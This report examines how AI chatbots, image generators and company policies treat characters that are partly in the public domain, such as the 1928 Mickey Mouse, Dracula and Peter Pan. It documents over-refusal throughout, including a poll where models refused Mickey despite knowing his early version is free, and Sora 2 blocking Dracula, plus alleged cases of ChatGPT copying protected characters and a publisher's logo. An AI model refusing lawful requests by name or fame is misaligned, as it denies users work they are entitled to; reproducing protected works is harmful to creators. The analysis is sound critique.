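| Character | Free source | Protected later version | Company people associate with it | Next change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winnie-the-Pooh | A. A. Milne's books of 1926 and 1928 | Disney's films, from 1966 | Disney | 1 January 2027, when Milne's text becomes free in countries that count 70 years from death |
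| Peter Pan | J. M. Barrie's novel (1911) and play (published 1928) | Disney's film of 1953 | Disney | 2049, for Disney's film |
| Bambi | Felix Salten's novel, with a US term counted from 1926 | Disney's film of 1942 | Disney | 2038, for Disney's film |
| Dracula | Bram Stoker's novel of 1897 | Universal's film of 1931 | Universal | 1 January 2027, for that film |
| Betty Boop | The cartoons of 1930 | Later cartoons with renewed copyrights | Fleischer Studios | 1 January 2027, for the cartoons of 1931 |

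Disney created none of the first three characters, so a filter that reacts to Disney's name will make a mistake whenever a user wants the character from the book. The low-budget horror film *Winnie-the-Pooh: Blood and Honey* came out a year after Milne's first Pooh book entered the public domain, and Santa Clara University's *The Courthouse of Mouse* calls it "100% legal". Many people disliked the film, but a refusal based on taste has nothing to do with copyright.

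The name Fleischer Studios doesn't reliably show who owns the protected version of Betty Boop. The company says it still holds copyright in the "fully developed" character, but in 2011 the Ninth Circuit ruled that it did not own the character's copyright. According to LLRX, the original studio sold its rights to Paramount in 1941 and later closed. The founders' heirs started a new company under the old name and tried to buy the rights back, but Paramount had never transferred the rights in the character to the companies they were buying from. The present studio may have acquired some rights since then, or may own only what particular later cartoons added. Anyone may use the 1930 Betty, whoever owns the rest.

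### What becomes free on 1 January 2027

Books, films and other works published in the United States in 1931 enter the public domain there on 1 January 2027, along with sound recordings from 1926. The 1931 works include that year's Mickey Mouse and Betty Boop cartoons, and Universal's *Dracula* and *Frankenstein*, which shaped how people picture the two monsters.

Stoker's Dracula first appears as an old man with a long white moustache. Most people picture someone closer to Bela Lugosi, who played him in 1931. The difference is greater for Frankenstein's monster. In Mary Shelley's novel he has yellow skin and flowing black hair, while the flat head and the bolts in his neck come from Universal's film. In December 2026, a user who asks for "Frankenstein's monster" is asking for a free character, but an image generator that adds the film's head and bolts is probably copying a protected design.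 In January 2027, the same picture will be free if it includes nothing from the sequels.

Testers can again compare a system's answers just before and after a change in legal status, as they could with Betty Boop a year earlier. The monster has an advantage over Betty as a test case because his name has been free all along. If a system reacts only to names, its answers should be the same before and after the change, but if it checks the design, it should become more willing to draw the flat-headed version.

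### One character in two countries

All these dates can differ between countries. Tintin, the young reporter drawn by the Belgian artist Hergé, first appeared in 1929, so his earliest version became free in the United States in January 2025. In the European Union, copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death. Hergé died in 1983, so Jenkins and Boyle say Tintin will become free there in 2054. For the 29 years in between, using the same drawing of the first Tintin may be lawful in New York but an infringement in Brussels.

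Courts have generally applied the law of the place where someone uses the work, although LLRX warns that the question can be more complicated. Prompts normally don't mention a country, so an image generator with users in both cities can't use them to determine which law applies. It could use the customer's location, but a customer in New York may be preparing a book for sale in Belgium.

US copyright law is sometimes stricter than the law elsewhere. The Public Domain Review's *What Will Enter the Public Domain in 2026?* (2025) lists New Zealand among the countries where copyright lasts only 50 years after the author's death. Agatha Christie died in 1976, so the Miss Marple novels she published in her lifetime become free there in January 2027. In the United States, the first of them, from 1930, is already free, but the second, from 1942, stays under copyright until 2038. A company that applied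 US dates everywhere would therefore restrict Miss Marple too much in New Zealand, as well as allowing too much for Tintin in Belgium.

### What trademark still restricts

Shortly before its copyright in *Steamboat Willie* expired, Disney said that people had associated Mickey with its stories and products since 1928, according to Fortune (2023). That kind of association matters in trademark law, which doesn't extend a copyright. But a copyright scholar told Michigan Public (2024) that trademark could in effect do so if courts let owners use it that way.

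The Supreme Court's main answer to this worry is *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). Fox's copyright in a television documentary about the Second World War had expired. The video company Dastar copied parts of the documentary, removed the credits and sold the result as its own production. Fox could no longer sue for copying, so it argued under trademark law that Dastar had misled buyers about where the work came from. The Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that the "origin" of goods means the company that produced the tapes on sale, not the author of the material on them.

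*Dastar* was about missing credits and did not involve a character that is also a logo. Disney can still object when someone uses Mickey as a brand, but the ruling makes it much harder to argue that every new Mickey cartoon infringes its trademark. Disney lost an older case that is closer to this situation. In 1951 it tried to stop another film producer from using the title *Alice in Wonderland*, and the court refused because Lewis Carroll's book was in the public domain and anyone had the right to film it.

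Courts also allow artists some uses of trademarks that are still in force. Artists may use a name to refer accurately to the character, and may put it in a title if it is relevant to the work and doesn't explicitly mislead people about who made it. University of Miami Business Law Review's *Trademark's Role After Copyright Expiration* is more cautious and warns that a new work could infringe Disney's marks if its Mickey looks too much like the present-day one. Resemblance does raise the risk of confusing buyers, but a clear label can reduce that risk.

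Fame matters legally in one part of trademark law, which gives a small group of very well-known marks extra protection against uses that weaken or tarnish them, even when nobody is confused. But the public must recognise the mark as a sign of who makes a product, as it does the Nike swoosh. A character can be famous without meeting that test, and the statute makes exceptions for artistic uses. So even under this rule, a filter that refused every famous name would block far more than the law prohibits.

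### Two disputes over early Mickey

Morgan & Morgan, a large American personal injury law firm, wanted to use *Steamboat Willie* in its advertisements. It asked Disney to confirm that it wouldn't sue, and Disney's lawyers replied that they didn't give legal advice to third parties, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2025). In September 2025 the firm sued Disney in a federal court in Florida, asking for a ruling that the advertisement was lawful. No judge ruled on the question, because the firm dropped the case that November, before Disney had filed anything or appeared in court, as Bloomberg Law's *Injury Firm Drops Steamboat Willie Ad Suit Against Disney* (2025) reported.

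The advertisement would have been a useful test because it falls between using Mickey in a new cartoon and using him as a brand. He would have appeared in a short film, which favours the firm, but the film was meant to sell legal services, and some viewers might have thought Disney had agreed to it. Disney's refusal to answer also means that an AI company can't count on settling such a question by asking the owner.

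Disney's 2025 suit against the Red Earth Group, a Hong Kong company that sells Satéur jewellery online, is a more ordinary trademark case. Disney accuses the company of making customers think its Mickey pieces are official merchandise. Disney alleges in its complaint that Red Earth intends to present Mickey "as its own brand identifier", according to Value the Markets' *Disney sues Hong Kong company it says is selling illegal Mickey Mouse*. If Disney can prove that, the expiry of the 1928 copyright is no defence, because Disney objects to the branding.

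Some prompts reveal how the picture will be used. If a user asks for the 1928 Mickey as a jewellery shop's logo, trademark law may well forbid that use, but it is less likely to forbid the same mouse in a comic strip.

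## What chatbots answer about Mickey Mouse, Peter Pan and the Gruffalo

A chatbot may refuse to draw the 1928 Mickey Mouse because it lacks the information that the copyright has expired, or it may have that information but follow a rule against drawing any version of Mickey. The user gets the same refusal either way. Telling the chatbot about the expiry should change its answer in the first case, but in the second its developer would have to change the rule.

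An online poll, a magazine's test from early 2024 and a recent complaint from a children's illustrator give some informal evidence about whether refusals follow copyright law or famous names. None of them compared public-domain and protected characters of equal fame, so they can't be used to measure the difference in refusal rates between the two groups.

### Forty-four answers about Mickey Mouse

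By May 2026 Opper, a company that sells developers access to AI models, had asked a range of models, "Can you generate the image of Mickey Mouse?" Each had to vote "Yes legal" or "No at all" and explain its vote. "No at all" won by 34 votes to 10.

The explanations are more useful than the votes, because some mention that the earliest Mickey is in the public domain and others don't.

| Models | Refused, early version not mentioned | Refused, early version mentioned | Allowed, early version mentioned |
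| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 and 3.1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemini, no version number | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 11 | 9 |

The one remaining vote is the Gemini 2.5 Flash answer that said yes because of its instructions, without mentioning the early version.

Most of the 23 answers in the first column describe Mickey Mouse as Disney's property and drawing him as infringement, with no exception for any version. At least four of the 23 came from models that had information about the early version, since they mentioned it in other answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused in all four of its answers but mentioned the early version in only two. Gemini 2.5 Flash also mentioned it in some refusals and left it out of others. The other 19 answers came from models that never mentioned it, and the poll can't show whether those models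 had the information.

The best evidence of a broader rule comes from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. All three of its answers said that the *Steamboat Willie* Mickey was in the public domain, and then refused. One called separating the free elements from the protected ones "nuanced", so "a blanket refusal is the most appropriate and compliant stance". Gemini 3.1 Pro cited the same expiry three times and said yes each time, so awareness of the expiry can't explain the difference. Open.Ed's *Copyright and Cartoon Mice*, from the University of Edinburgh, suggests the 1928 Mickey to people who need a cartoon mouse for their slides, but a chatbot with a blanket rule would turn them away.

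The other eight refusals that mentioned the early version are harder to interpret. Four relied mainly on trademark, and three of these said the risk extended even to the public-domain Mickey. Those refusals may have been attempts to apply the law, although trademark is a weak reason to refuse a drawing whose purpose is unstated. The remaining four mostly said that the modern Mickey is still protected. That may be a reasonable reading of the question, because someone who asks for Mickey Mouse without giving a year probably expects the modern one. The same models might have agreed to a request for the 1928 version.

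Seven refusals also mentioned how actively Disney defends its rights, which affects the chance of a lawsuit but not whether a copyright has expired. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that its answer applied to "most recognizable copyrighted characters from major entertainment companies". That description includes both fame and corporate ownership, the two proxies a tester would worry about most. This is a reason to test for the proxies, but it doesn't prove that they influenced the answers, because a model's explanation isn't always the real cause of its answer.

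Even the models that answered yes got some details wrong. An answer from Gemini 3.1 Pro and one from a model listed only as "Gemini Flash" described white gloves as a protected feature. The gloves are already free to use, so a user who followed that advice would leave them off unnecessarily.

### Why 34 to 10 is not a refusal rate

The two options did not suit a character who is only partly in the public domain. The most accurate answer is "yes, in his early form", but models had to choose between "Yes legal" and "No at all". Gemini 2.5 Flash answered seven times, and its answers fell into all three columns of the table, plus an occasional yes vote. A third option might have removed some of that disagreement.

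"Can you" was also ambiguous because it could refer to ability, permission or law, and the wording "Yes legal" pushed the models towards law. In one answer, Claude Sonnet 4 said it had "technical capabilities to generate images", but it produces only text and could draw only by writing code. Nobody asked any of the models for a picture, so the poll doesn't show how they would respond to an actual request.

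Repeated entries distort the totals too. Opper advertises the poll as covering 48 models, but the 44 answers come from only 17 model names, all Google's or Anthropic's. Three small Gemini models with four entries each gave 12 of the 23 answers that left out the early version. When each name is counted once, a majority still refused: twelve models always refused, four always said yes and one gave both answers. However, Opper, which sells access to models, chose the list and gave no reason for the repeats.

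In the poll, all eleven answers from the Gemini 3 generation mentioned the early version, but four still refused. This suggests that, at least for these models, learning that *Steamboat Willie* is in the public domain would not change their answers.

### Peter Pan in January 2024

In January 2024, just after the first Mickey cartoons entered the public domain, the journalist Avram Piltch asked six image services to draw Mickey Mouse, Bugs Bunny and Darth Vader by name for Tom's Hardware's *Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking pot*. Five of them drew all three characters. ChatGPT, which then used OpenAI's DALL·E 3 generator, refused all three. For Mickey it answered, "I'm unable to create images of copyrighted characters like Mickey Mouse", and offered an original character instead.

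Piltch then asked ChatGPT for Peter Pan, and it drew him. The picture did not show Disney's cartoon version.

Peter Pan is a useful test because he is famous and many people know him from a Disney film that is still under copyright. A crude filter that refused every famous name, or every name linked to Disney, would have refused him. A system that accepted the name and then drew the most familiar version would have produced Disney's. ChatGPT avoided both errors. A single success is enough to answer people who doubt that AI models can separate the free version of a character from the protected one at all, but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

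Piltch concluded that ChatGPT "did know" Peter Pan was in the public domain. That could also explain why it refused Mickey, because Barrie's Peter Pan had been widely treated as free to use for many years, while Mickey's first films had been free for only a few weeks and the model had learned from older text. But a blocklist that included Mickey and not Peter Pan would have produced the same results. The non-Disney picture could have come from the way ChatGPT rewrote prompts before passing them on. When Piltch asked for the actor Christopher Lambert's character from the film *Highlander*, ChatGPT said it would keep the character's general traits without making him look like the actor, and the result looked nothing like the film.

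Other results from the same test make it less likely that ChatGPT understood copyright well. When Piltch asked for a "video game plumber", it drew Nintendo's Mario, and when he asked for a "video game hedgehog", it drew Sega's Sonic. Both characters are protected, but ChatGPT drew them because he had described them without naming them. Its check at the time seems to have relied heavily on names, even if it treated some names more sensibly than others.

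The chatbot also refused to draw Peter Pan smoking, saying it wouldn't show children's characters doing such things. That refusal had nothing to do with copyright, so testers shouldn't count it as a failure to recognise a public-domain character. Test prompts should ask for something harmless to avoid this confusion.

Microsoft's Bing Image Generator used the same DALL·E 3 model as ChatGPT but drew the characters that ChatGPT had refused to draw, so the difference must have come from what each company added around the model. When Piltch asked Microsoft's Copilot assistant for Mickey smoking a cigarette, it declined, citing its ethical guidelines and Disney's terms of service, but showed four pictures of Mickey smoking directly below the refusal. The text and the pictures presumably came from separate parts of the system. This is a good reason to be careful with the Mickey poll, which collected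 only text.

The Peter Pan result provides almost no evidence about current systems. It comes from one journalist testing one public-domain character, with no count of attempts, and OpenAI has since replaced the generator. It does show that a consumer product could already handle one partly public-domain character correctly in early 2024.

### The Gruffalo and other characters without a Hollywood owner

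Mickey and Peter Pan are both associated with Disney. The Gruffalo, a monster from a 1999 British picture book written by Julia Donaldson and illustrated by Axel Scheffler, isn't associated with a Hollywood studio. Scheffler is still alive, so his drawings will stay under copyright for decades. There is no public-domain version for a chatbot to confuse with the protected one, so a system that followed the law should refuse requests for the Gruffalo more readily than requests for Mickey.

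*Illustrator des Grüffelo erwägt Klage gegen OpenAI* (Schäfer, October 2026) reported that users could easily recreate the Gruffalo with ChatGPT. Scheffler, the character's illustrator, had seen AI pictures of his characters at Oktoberfest and in Silicon Valley. He told the BBC that what they showed was "clearly my mouse, my Gruffalo", according to News Made Clear's *Gruffalo illustrator considers legal action against AI firms* (2026). He said he was seriously considering legal action.

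AI companies usually defend the use of copyrighted works in training. TechRadar's *The Gruffalo's illustrator is 'seriously considering' suing AI companies* suggests that what happens when a generator produces a recognisable copy of a protected character is arguably more relevant to Scheffler's complaint. An intellectual property lawyer told the BBC that such a distinctive character could help Scheffler's case, but that infringement could still be hard to prove.

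German-language publishers have made similar complaints, and two have gone to court. In August 2026, the publisher Carlsen sued OpenAI, joined by the author and the illustrator of *Das NEINhorn*, a children's book about a unicorn who keeps saying no (Weber, 2026, *Marc-Uwe Kling und Carlsen Verlag verklagen OpenAI wegen Urheberrechtsverletzung*). Penguin Random House has sued in Munich over imitations of the Little Dragon Coconut (Deutschlandfunk, 2026, *"Der kleine Drache Kokosnuss" in den Fängen der KI*). The same problem has arisen with ChatGPT and the Swiss children's character Globi. *«Globi und die dreisten Diebe»* (Diemer, 2026) describes a double standard in which AI companies don't dare touch Mickey Mouse but leave the heroes of German-language children's books unprotected.

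According to *Carlsen gegen OpenAI* (Januschewsky, 2026), the publisher Carlsen alleges that a one-line request for a new NEINhorn story is enough to get a finished book from ChatGPT, with a cover, an invented ISBN and Carlsen's own logo. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but if they are right, ChatGPT had learned to associate the character with its publisher and produced the book anyway. This was probably because nothing in the system treated this owner's character as a reason to refuse, rather than because it lacked information about who owned the NEINhorn. The logo also makes the imitation look official, which is much closer to the confusion that trademark law is meant to prevent than a plain drawing of Mickey would be.

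A model can make either error even when it has the relevant information. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite refused even though it had information that a version of Mickey was free to use, and ChatGPT didn't refuse even though it apparently had information about who published the NEINhorn.

The evidence suggests that chatbots protect characters with powerful owners and ignore the rest, but it has a large gap. People complain when a chatbot draws their character, and nobody writes an article when it declines, so these cases can't show how often ChatGPT refuses characters with small owners. An owner's power is also hard to separate from a character's fame. The NEINhorn is a bestseller in German but little known elsewhere, so a system based only on worldwide fame would miss it too. The Moomins would make a better test, since they are known around the world and a family company in Finland controls the rights.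 ChatGPT also drew Mario in 2024, even though Nintendo is a powerful owner.

Powerful owners might still do better, because protection that depends on complaints favours owners who notice the copying and have lawyers. Haughton found in *Google Gemini Blocking Disney-Related Generative Content, But Testing Proves Otherwise* that Google began blocking Disney prompts in Gemini after a legal threat from Disney, though some still worked. OpenAI told the BBC that it was talking to rights holders and responding to copyright complaints. Scheffler learned of the Gruffalo pictures because someone sent them to him, and Schäfer notes that several parties share the rights to the character, which makes it harder for Scheffler to sue.

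## What company policies say about characters

A chatbot that has information about the 1928 Mickey Mouse but refuses to draw him may be following a rule its developer chose. Companies publish some of these rules. Adobe Stock, a marketplace where artists license pictures to customers, bans the names of fictional characters. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mainly address infringement, so they don't rule out public-domain characters, but they also don't explain how to recognise one. None of these rules distinguishes early versions of a character from later ones.

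In December 2026, copyright no longer prevents a designer in the United States from generating and selling a poster of Mickey as he looked in *Steamboat Willie*. Trademark law might still prevent it if buyers thought the poster came from Disney.

### Adobe Stock's ban on names

Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* (version of 2 September 2026) bars contributors from putting a fictional character's name in a picture's title, its keywords or the prompt that generates it. The examples are Spiderman, Pikachu, Catwoman, Gandalf and Daenerys Targaryen. All five are still under copyright in the United States, but the rule isn't limited to copyrighted characters. Read literally, it also covers Robin Hood, Cinderella and perhaps Santa Claus.

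The ban extends beyond names. Contributors may not "reference" a character, name a film or comic, or use phrases such as "inspired by", so changing "Mickey Mouse" to "the mouse from *Steamboat Willie*" would not help the designer.

Leaving every reference out of the title and keywords probably wouldn't help either. Adobe's *Intellectual property guidelines*, dated 11 June 2026, list characters among the things contributors cannot submit, and exclude any picture that depicts a trademark. A picture of a recognisable Mickey may well depict one.

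Adobe makes an exception for "illustrative editorial" pictures, which illustrate articles rather than advertise products. The exception covers photographs, illustrations and vector drawings, but not generative AI. Adobe could accept a hand-drawn 1928 Mickey for an article about copyright, but would have to reject the same picture if it were AI-generated. For commercial use, the policy excludes named characters in every type of content, not just AI-generated images.

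### A "legal right" to a character nobody owns

Adobe's other pages are less strict. In an FAQ dated 11 June 2026, Adobe tells contributors not to submit work whose prompts refer to fictional characters "unless you have the legal rights". Anyone in the United States may copy the 1928 Mickey, so the designer could argue that she has those rights.

She might find this hard to prove. Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines*, from the same date, give a signed release as an example of a legal right. Nobody can sign a release for Robin Hood because nobody owns him, so if Adobe insists on a release, the exception works only for characters that somebody still controls.

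The guidelines also warn contributors not to put "famous characters/brands" in their prompts. This rule explicitly refers to fame, which does not affect whether a copyright has expired.

Adobe's guidelines ban all names of fictional characters, but they ban references to creative works only when those works are "still in copyright". On that list alone, the designer could mention *Steamboat Willie* but not Mickey Mouse. The FAQ allows artists' styles only if contributors verify that the artist's work is out of copyright and that no other rights apply. Contributors who are unsure are told not to submit. Some of Adobe's rules therefore relax when a copyright expires, but its rule on characters doesn't clearly do so.

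Contributors have been confused about this for years. An older version of Adobe's *Generative AI FAQ* put character names and copyrighted works in the same sentence, so "still in copyright" could be read as applying to both. In April 2024 Nancy O'Shea, a user with the title of community expert on Adobe's forum, replied in *I have a question about the new clarification on generative AI submission* that characters not protected by copyright were allowed. But when tabithab27610608 asked about Shakespeare and Beethoven in *Filling out model release for public figures dead for more than 100 years*, O'Shea answered that pictures of them would break the rules.

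Neither reply was an official ruling. PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock Getting New Tools to Protect Real Artists From AI-Generated Harm* (2024) reported that Adobe sent contributors a notice with the flat ban on character names in July 2024. The current guidelines list names and works separately and apply the copyright condition only to works, which makes O'Shea's reading of the character rule harder to defend.

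### OpenAI's rules for users and for models

OpenAI's *Usage policies*, effective 20 November 2026, prohibit "attempts to infringe on intellectual property rights of others". They don't mention fictional characters or the public domain. The word "attempts" emphasizes what the user is trying to do. The designer is asking for the public-domain version, so she isn't attempting to infringe copyright, even if the generator adds a feature from a later cartoon by mistake. Asking for a Disney logo in the corner would be different.

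OpenAI's Model Spec is a separate document that sets out how its models should behave. The 27 October 2025 version requires models to "respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights" while trying to be helpful (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, but the summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 updates in its *Model Release Notes* don't mention intellectual property.

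"Respect creators" could mean more than avoiding infringement. When a copyright expires, its former owner may still dislike new uses of the character, and the Spec doesn't settle whether a model should consider the former owner's wishes. One of its examples suggests that the law matters more than those wishes. The model declines to reproduce the lyrics of a song "not in the public domain", which implies that it could reproduce lyrics that are. The section has no example about characters.

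OpenAI also gives this rule "root" authority, so neither users nor developers can override it. If the designer wrote that the 1928 Mickey was in the public domain, she would be arguing that the rule doesn't forbid the picture, not asking the model to ignore the rule. A model that treated her argument as an attempt to override the rule would refuse her even when she was right.

The Spec's privacy section handles a similar division more clearly. The model should give a user the mayor's office phone number but withhold the personal one, and OpenAI marks refusing to give the office number as a violation. Both numbers belong to the same person, just as Mickey's public-domain and protected features belong to the same character. A similar pair of examples, one with the 1928 Mickey and one with a later version, would show that refusing a request for the 1928 Mickey is also a mistake.

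### Anthropic's and Google's rules

Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, users may not "infringe, misappropriate, or violate the intellectual property rights of a third party". ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, lists the current version as effective from 12 November 2026. The clause appears under a heading about breaking the law, which ties it closely to legal status. The next item refers to other laws "in your jurisdiction", which suggests that the user's own country matters. That would help decide whether a character like Tintin is protected, but not when a designer sells abroad.

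Anthropic also publishes the system prompts, or standing instructions, for its Claude website and mobile apps. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that the newer instructions firmly discourage reproducing lyrics. A rule about lyrics is a poor guide to drawing a character, because copying a whole song takes the author's exact words, whereas a drawing of the 1928 Mickey in a new scene may use only public-domain features.

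Google's policy for Imagen also prohibits infringement, so its wording may allow the designer's poster. The generator's "Third-party content" filter might still block it.

### The Mickey poster under each rule

| Rule and version | What it restricts | Where it mentions expired copyright or the public domain | The 1928 Mickey poster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adobe's content policy, 2 September 2026 | Names of and references to characters | Nowhere | Refused |
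| Adobe's FAQ, 11 June 2026 | References to characters without "the legal rights" | Only for artists' styles | Arguable |
| OpenAI's usage policies, 20 November 2026 | Attempts to infringe | Nowhere | Allowed, unless it infringes Disney's trademark |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, 27 October 2025 | Failing to respect creators and their rights | In the example about lyrics | Undetermined, but probably allowed |
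| Anthropic's usage policy, 12 November 2026 | Infringement | Not in the clause on intellectual property | Allowed, unless it infringes Disney's trademark |

None of the rules in the table makes an owner's wishes the test, although Adobe comes close when it suggests a signed release.

The companies also handle doubtful cases differently. Adobe makes contributors responsible for checking their rights, can remove their pictures or close their accounts, and lets them appeal. For its current image generator, OpenAI uses automated checks before and after generation. Its usage policies let users appeal enforcement mistakes, but it is unclear from them whether that includes a single refused picture. Anthropic's clause doesn't specify who decides such cases.

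If OpenAI's generator made the poster, the designer could still face a claim from Disney. In its *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, OpenAI promises to indemnify API and enterprise customers, which means it will cover certain legal claims over their output. The indemnity excludes trademark claims based on using the output in trade, and trademark is the main remaining risk for the 1928 Mickey. It also excludes output that the customer has modified, so adding a title in another company's software could end the protection altogether.

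That weakens one argument for refusing to make the picture. The customer knows how she will sell the poster and bears the trademark risk, so she is better placed than the generator to decide whether to take that risk.

### For and against rules based on names

A rule based on names is easy to apply. Software can search titles and keywords for "Mickey Mouse", and reviewers don't have to find out when he first wore gloves or look up a copyright renewal. Contributors can predict the outcome before they start a picture. The rule also produces the same result in New York and Brussels, which helps a company that doesn't want to check every sale against the law of the buyer's country.

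Adobe Stock has a better reason for caution than most image generators. Its older FAQ required contributors to promise they had all the rights for "commercial use in all media". The designer may have the right to sell her poster, but she can't promise that every later customer may put Mickey on any product or use him as a logo. A marketplace that sells such broad permission could reasonably exclude characters with active trademarks, even when their copyrights have expired.

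That argument doesn't apply to Robin Hood, who has no single owner to object. Parts of the rule are also hard to enforce. Adobe can read a title, but it normally can't see the prompt when a contributor uses another company's generator. A contributor can also describe a protected character without naming it, so reviewers still have to look at the picture.

The main objection is that rules based on names block uses that copyright law allows. Adobe's ban on names will not change on 1 January 2027, when works from 1931 enter the public domain. Such rules also give owners extra protection without their having to ask for it. The Doyle estate had to write to a publisher to stop an unlicensed Sherlock Holmes book, but a marketplace that bans every character's name excludes even the Holmes of the early, public-domain stories without any request from the estate.

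The case for banning a character's name is reasonable for a marketplace that sells pictures for almost any purpose, but much weaker for a general-purpose image generator. A contributor whom Adobe Stock turns away can still sell the picture elsewhere, while a generator that bans the name prevents users from making the picture with that tool, even for private use.

Adobe could keep most of the convenience with a narrower rule. It could allow a character's name when the contributor identifies a public-domain source work, and have reviewers compare the picture with that work. This would take more work than searching for names, but only when contributors used the exception. Adobe could still exclude characters whose trademarks make broad commercial licensing too risky.

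### Broad policies and failures to follow them

When Adobe rejects a poster because its title contains "Mickey Mouse", it is following a policy that is broader than copyright law, and the result would change only if Adobe rewrote the policy. The refusal may still count as over-refusal, because Adobe says its guidelines are meant to protect intellectual property, and nobody owns the copyright in the 1928 version of Mickey.

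A chatbot that refuses the same poster under a rule against infringement may be misapplying its policy. Claude's eight refusals in the Opper poll might be examples, since Anthropic's usage policy prohibits only infringement. However, the poll's question didn't specify the 1928 version.

Even refusing a clear request for that version wouldn't strictly breach a usage policy, because these policies restrict what customers may do and don't require the company to fulfil every lawful request. OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. The Model Spec is a better standard for judging refusals because it covers the model's own behaviour and lists some unnecessary refusals as violations.

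The Spec is still a poor guide to what the models do. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to make "intended model behavior" explicit, and acknowledges in the October 2025 version that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. Models can err by refusing a free character or by producing a protected one. If the publisher Carlsen's allegations about ChatGPT and the NEINhorn are true, ChatGPT made the second error, because copying a protected character and its publisher's logo is hard to reconcile with respect for creators' rights.

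Companies may also have more detailed, unpublished rules. OpenAI says the public Spec may omit some details but is fully consistent with OpenAI's intentions. 404 Media reported that Sora 2 refused a request for Dracula with a message citing "similarity to third-party content". Similarity is a much broader test than infringement, since a lawful drawing of a public-domain character is supposed to resemble the original. The message alone doesn't show whether OpenAI chose the broader test for Sora or a filter misapplied a narrower one.

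## Sora 2 and Gemini after the studios complained

At launch, Sora 2 drew almost anyone's characters unless the owner objected. OpenAI had changed that rule by the time the app refused Dracula eight days later. Google's Gemini changed in a similar way a few months after that, following a letter from Disney. No copyright in the characters expired or revived during either episode, but the owners complained, so the two cases give some idea of how far complaints drive refusals.

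### Sora 2's first eight days

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. Barkin's *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* describes a launch policy that required copyright owners who didn't want their work in the app to submit a separate opt-out request for each character or video. OpenAI had warned the studios only a few days before the release, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI*.

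Users quickly filled the app with SpongeBob, Pikachu and Star Wars. Disney wrote to OpenAI that using its characters without authorization was infringement, and that Disney didn't have to "opt out" of anything to keep its rights. Disney had the stronger argument, because copyright law normally requires the person copying to have permission or a defence such as fair use, whether or not the owner has objected in advance.

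By Friday 3 October OpenAI was adding blocks to Sora. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders "more granular control over generation of characters", similar to the opt-in rule that the app already applied to real people's likenesses. He said rights holders would be able to decide how the app used their characters, "including not at all". On Monday 6 October the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade group, said this wasn't enough and called for "immediate and decisive action".

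Two days later, 404 Media reported that Sora 2 was refusing Steamboat Willie, Winnie the Pooh and Dracula. The new blocks also made the opposite error that week by letting protected material through. TheWrap's reporter still got videos with Godzilla and the TIE fighters from Star Wars.

The switch to opt-in may explain the refusals of public-domain characters. An opt-out rule lets the app draw Dracula because nobody has objected, but an opt-in rule, taken literally, blocks him because Bram Stoker's copyright has expired and nobody can give permission. To follow copyright law, an opt-in rule would need an exception for characters that require no permission. OpenAI may not have built its filter this way, but a filter without that exception would produce the refusals that 404 Media found.

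### Why Dracula is the most telling refusal

A cautious lawyer could defend refusing the other two. The first Mickey cartoons had been in the public domain in the United States for only 21 months, and Disney still uses Mickey as a trademark and had just complained about Sora. Milne's Pooh books were still under copyright in countries that count 70 years from the author's death, and many people think of Disney's version of the bear.

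None of this explains how the models treat Dracula. Stoker published the novel in 1897 and died in 1912, so its copyright has expired under both the American rule and the 70-year rule. Text describing the novel as in the public domain was available long before anyone trained a video model. Disney doesn't own the best-known Dracula, so its letter can't be the reason.

The best remaining excuse for refusing Dracula is Universal's 1931 film, which was still under copyright in October 2025. It would have been right to block a finished video that closely copied Bela Lugosi's Dracula, but that doesn't justify refusing the character in general. The message that 404 Media received mentioned only "similarity to third-party content".

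The refusal came from one prompt by one journalist, in a week when users complained that they could hardly generate anything. The filter may have been crude and rushed, but even then the refusal shows that OpenAI was willing to release a filter that blocked one of the legally safest famous characters.

### The Disney licence

On 11 December 2025, Disney (2025) announced a three-year agreement to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for Sora and ChatGPT's image generator. They included Mickey and Minnie Mouse, Cinderella, characters from *Frozen*, Darth Vader and Iron Man. Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants (rights to buy more shares). The companies still had to negotiate the definitive agreements, and Disney expected users to start making videos in early 2026.

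That plan ended within months. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI said it would discontinue Sora and that it and Disney were winding down their partnership (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal*, 2026). Videomaker's *Disney exits $1 billion deal after OpenAI announces the end of Sora* described what the licence "would have meant" for users, which suggests that the characters never became available. Disney said it would keep working with AI platforms (NPR, *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app*, 2026). In November 2026, Disney announced a partnership with Adobe on generative models tailored to Disney's own properties (Manfredi, *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*, 2026).

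If the licence had taken effect, Sora could have switched from refusing a character to drawing it even though no copyright had expired. Elsa, for example, would still have been protected, but Disney's permission would have made drawing her lawful. A tester would have to exclude licensed characters from the refusal gap, because a system that drew them with permission would otherwise appear to ignore copyright.

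Nobody in the United States needs Disney's permission under copyright to draw the 1928 Mickey. If Sora refused to draw him before Disney granted a licence and drew him afterwards, it would be requiring Disney's consent for a character that Disney's copyright doesn't cover. The same would apply to Cinderella as she appears in the old fairy tale. Under such a rule, Stoker's Dracula would stay blocked, because no company could license him.

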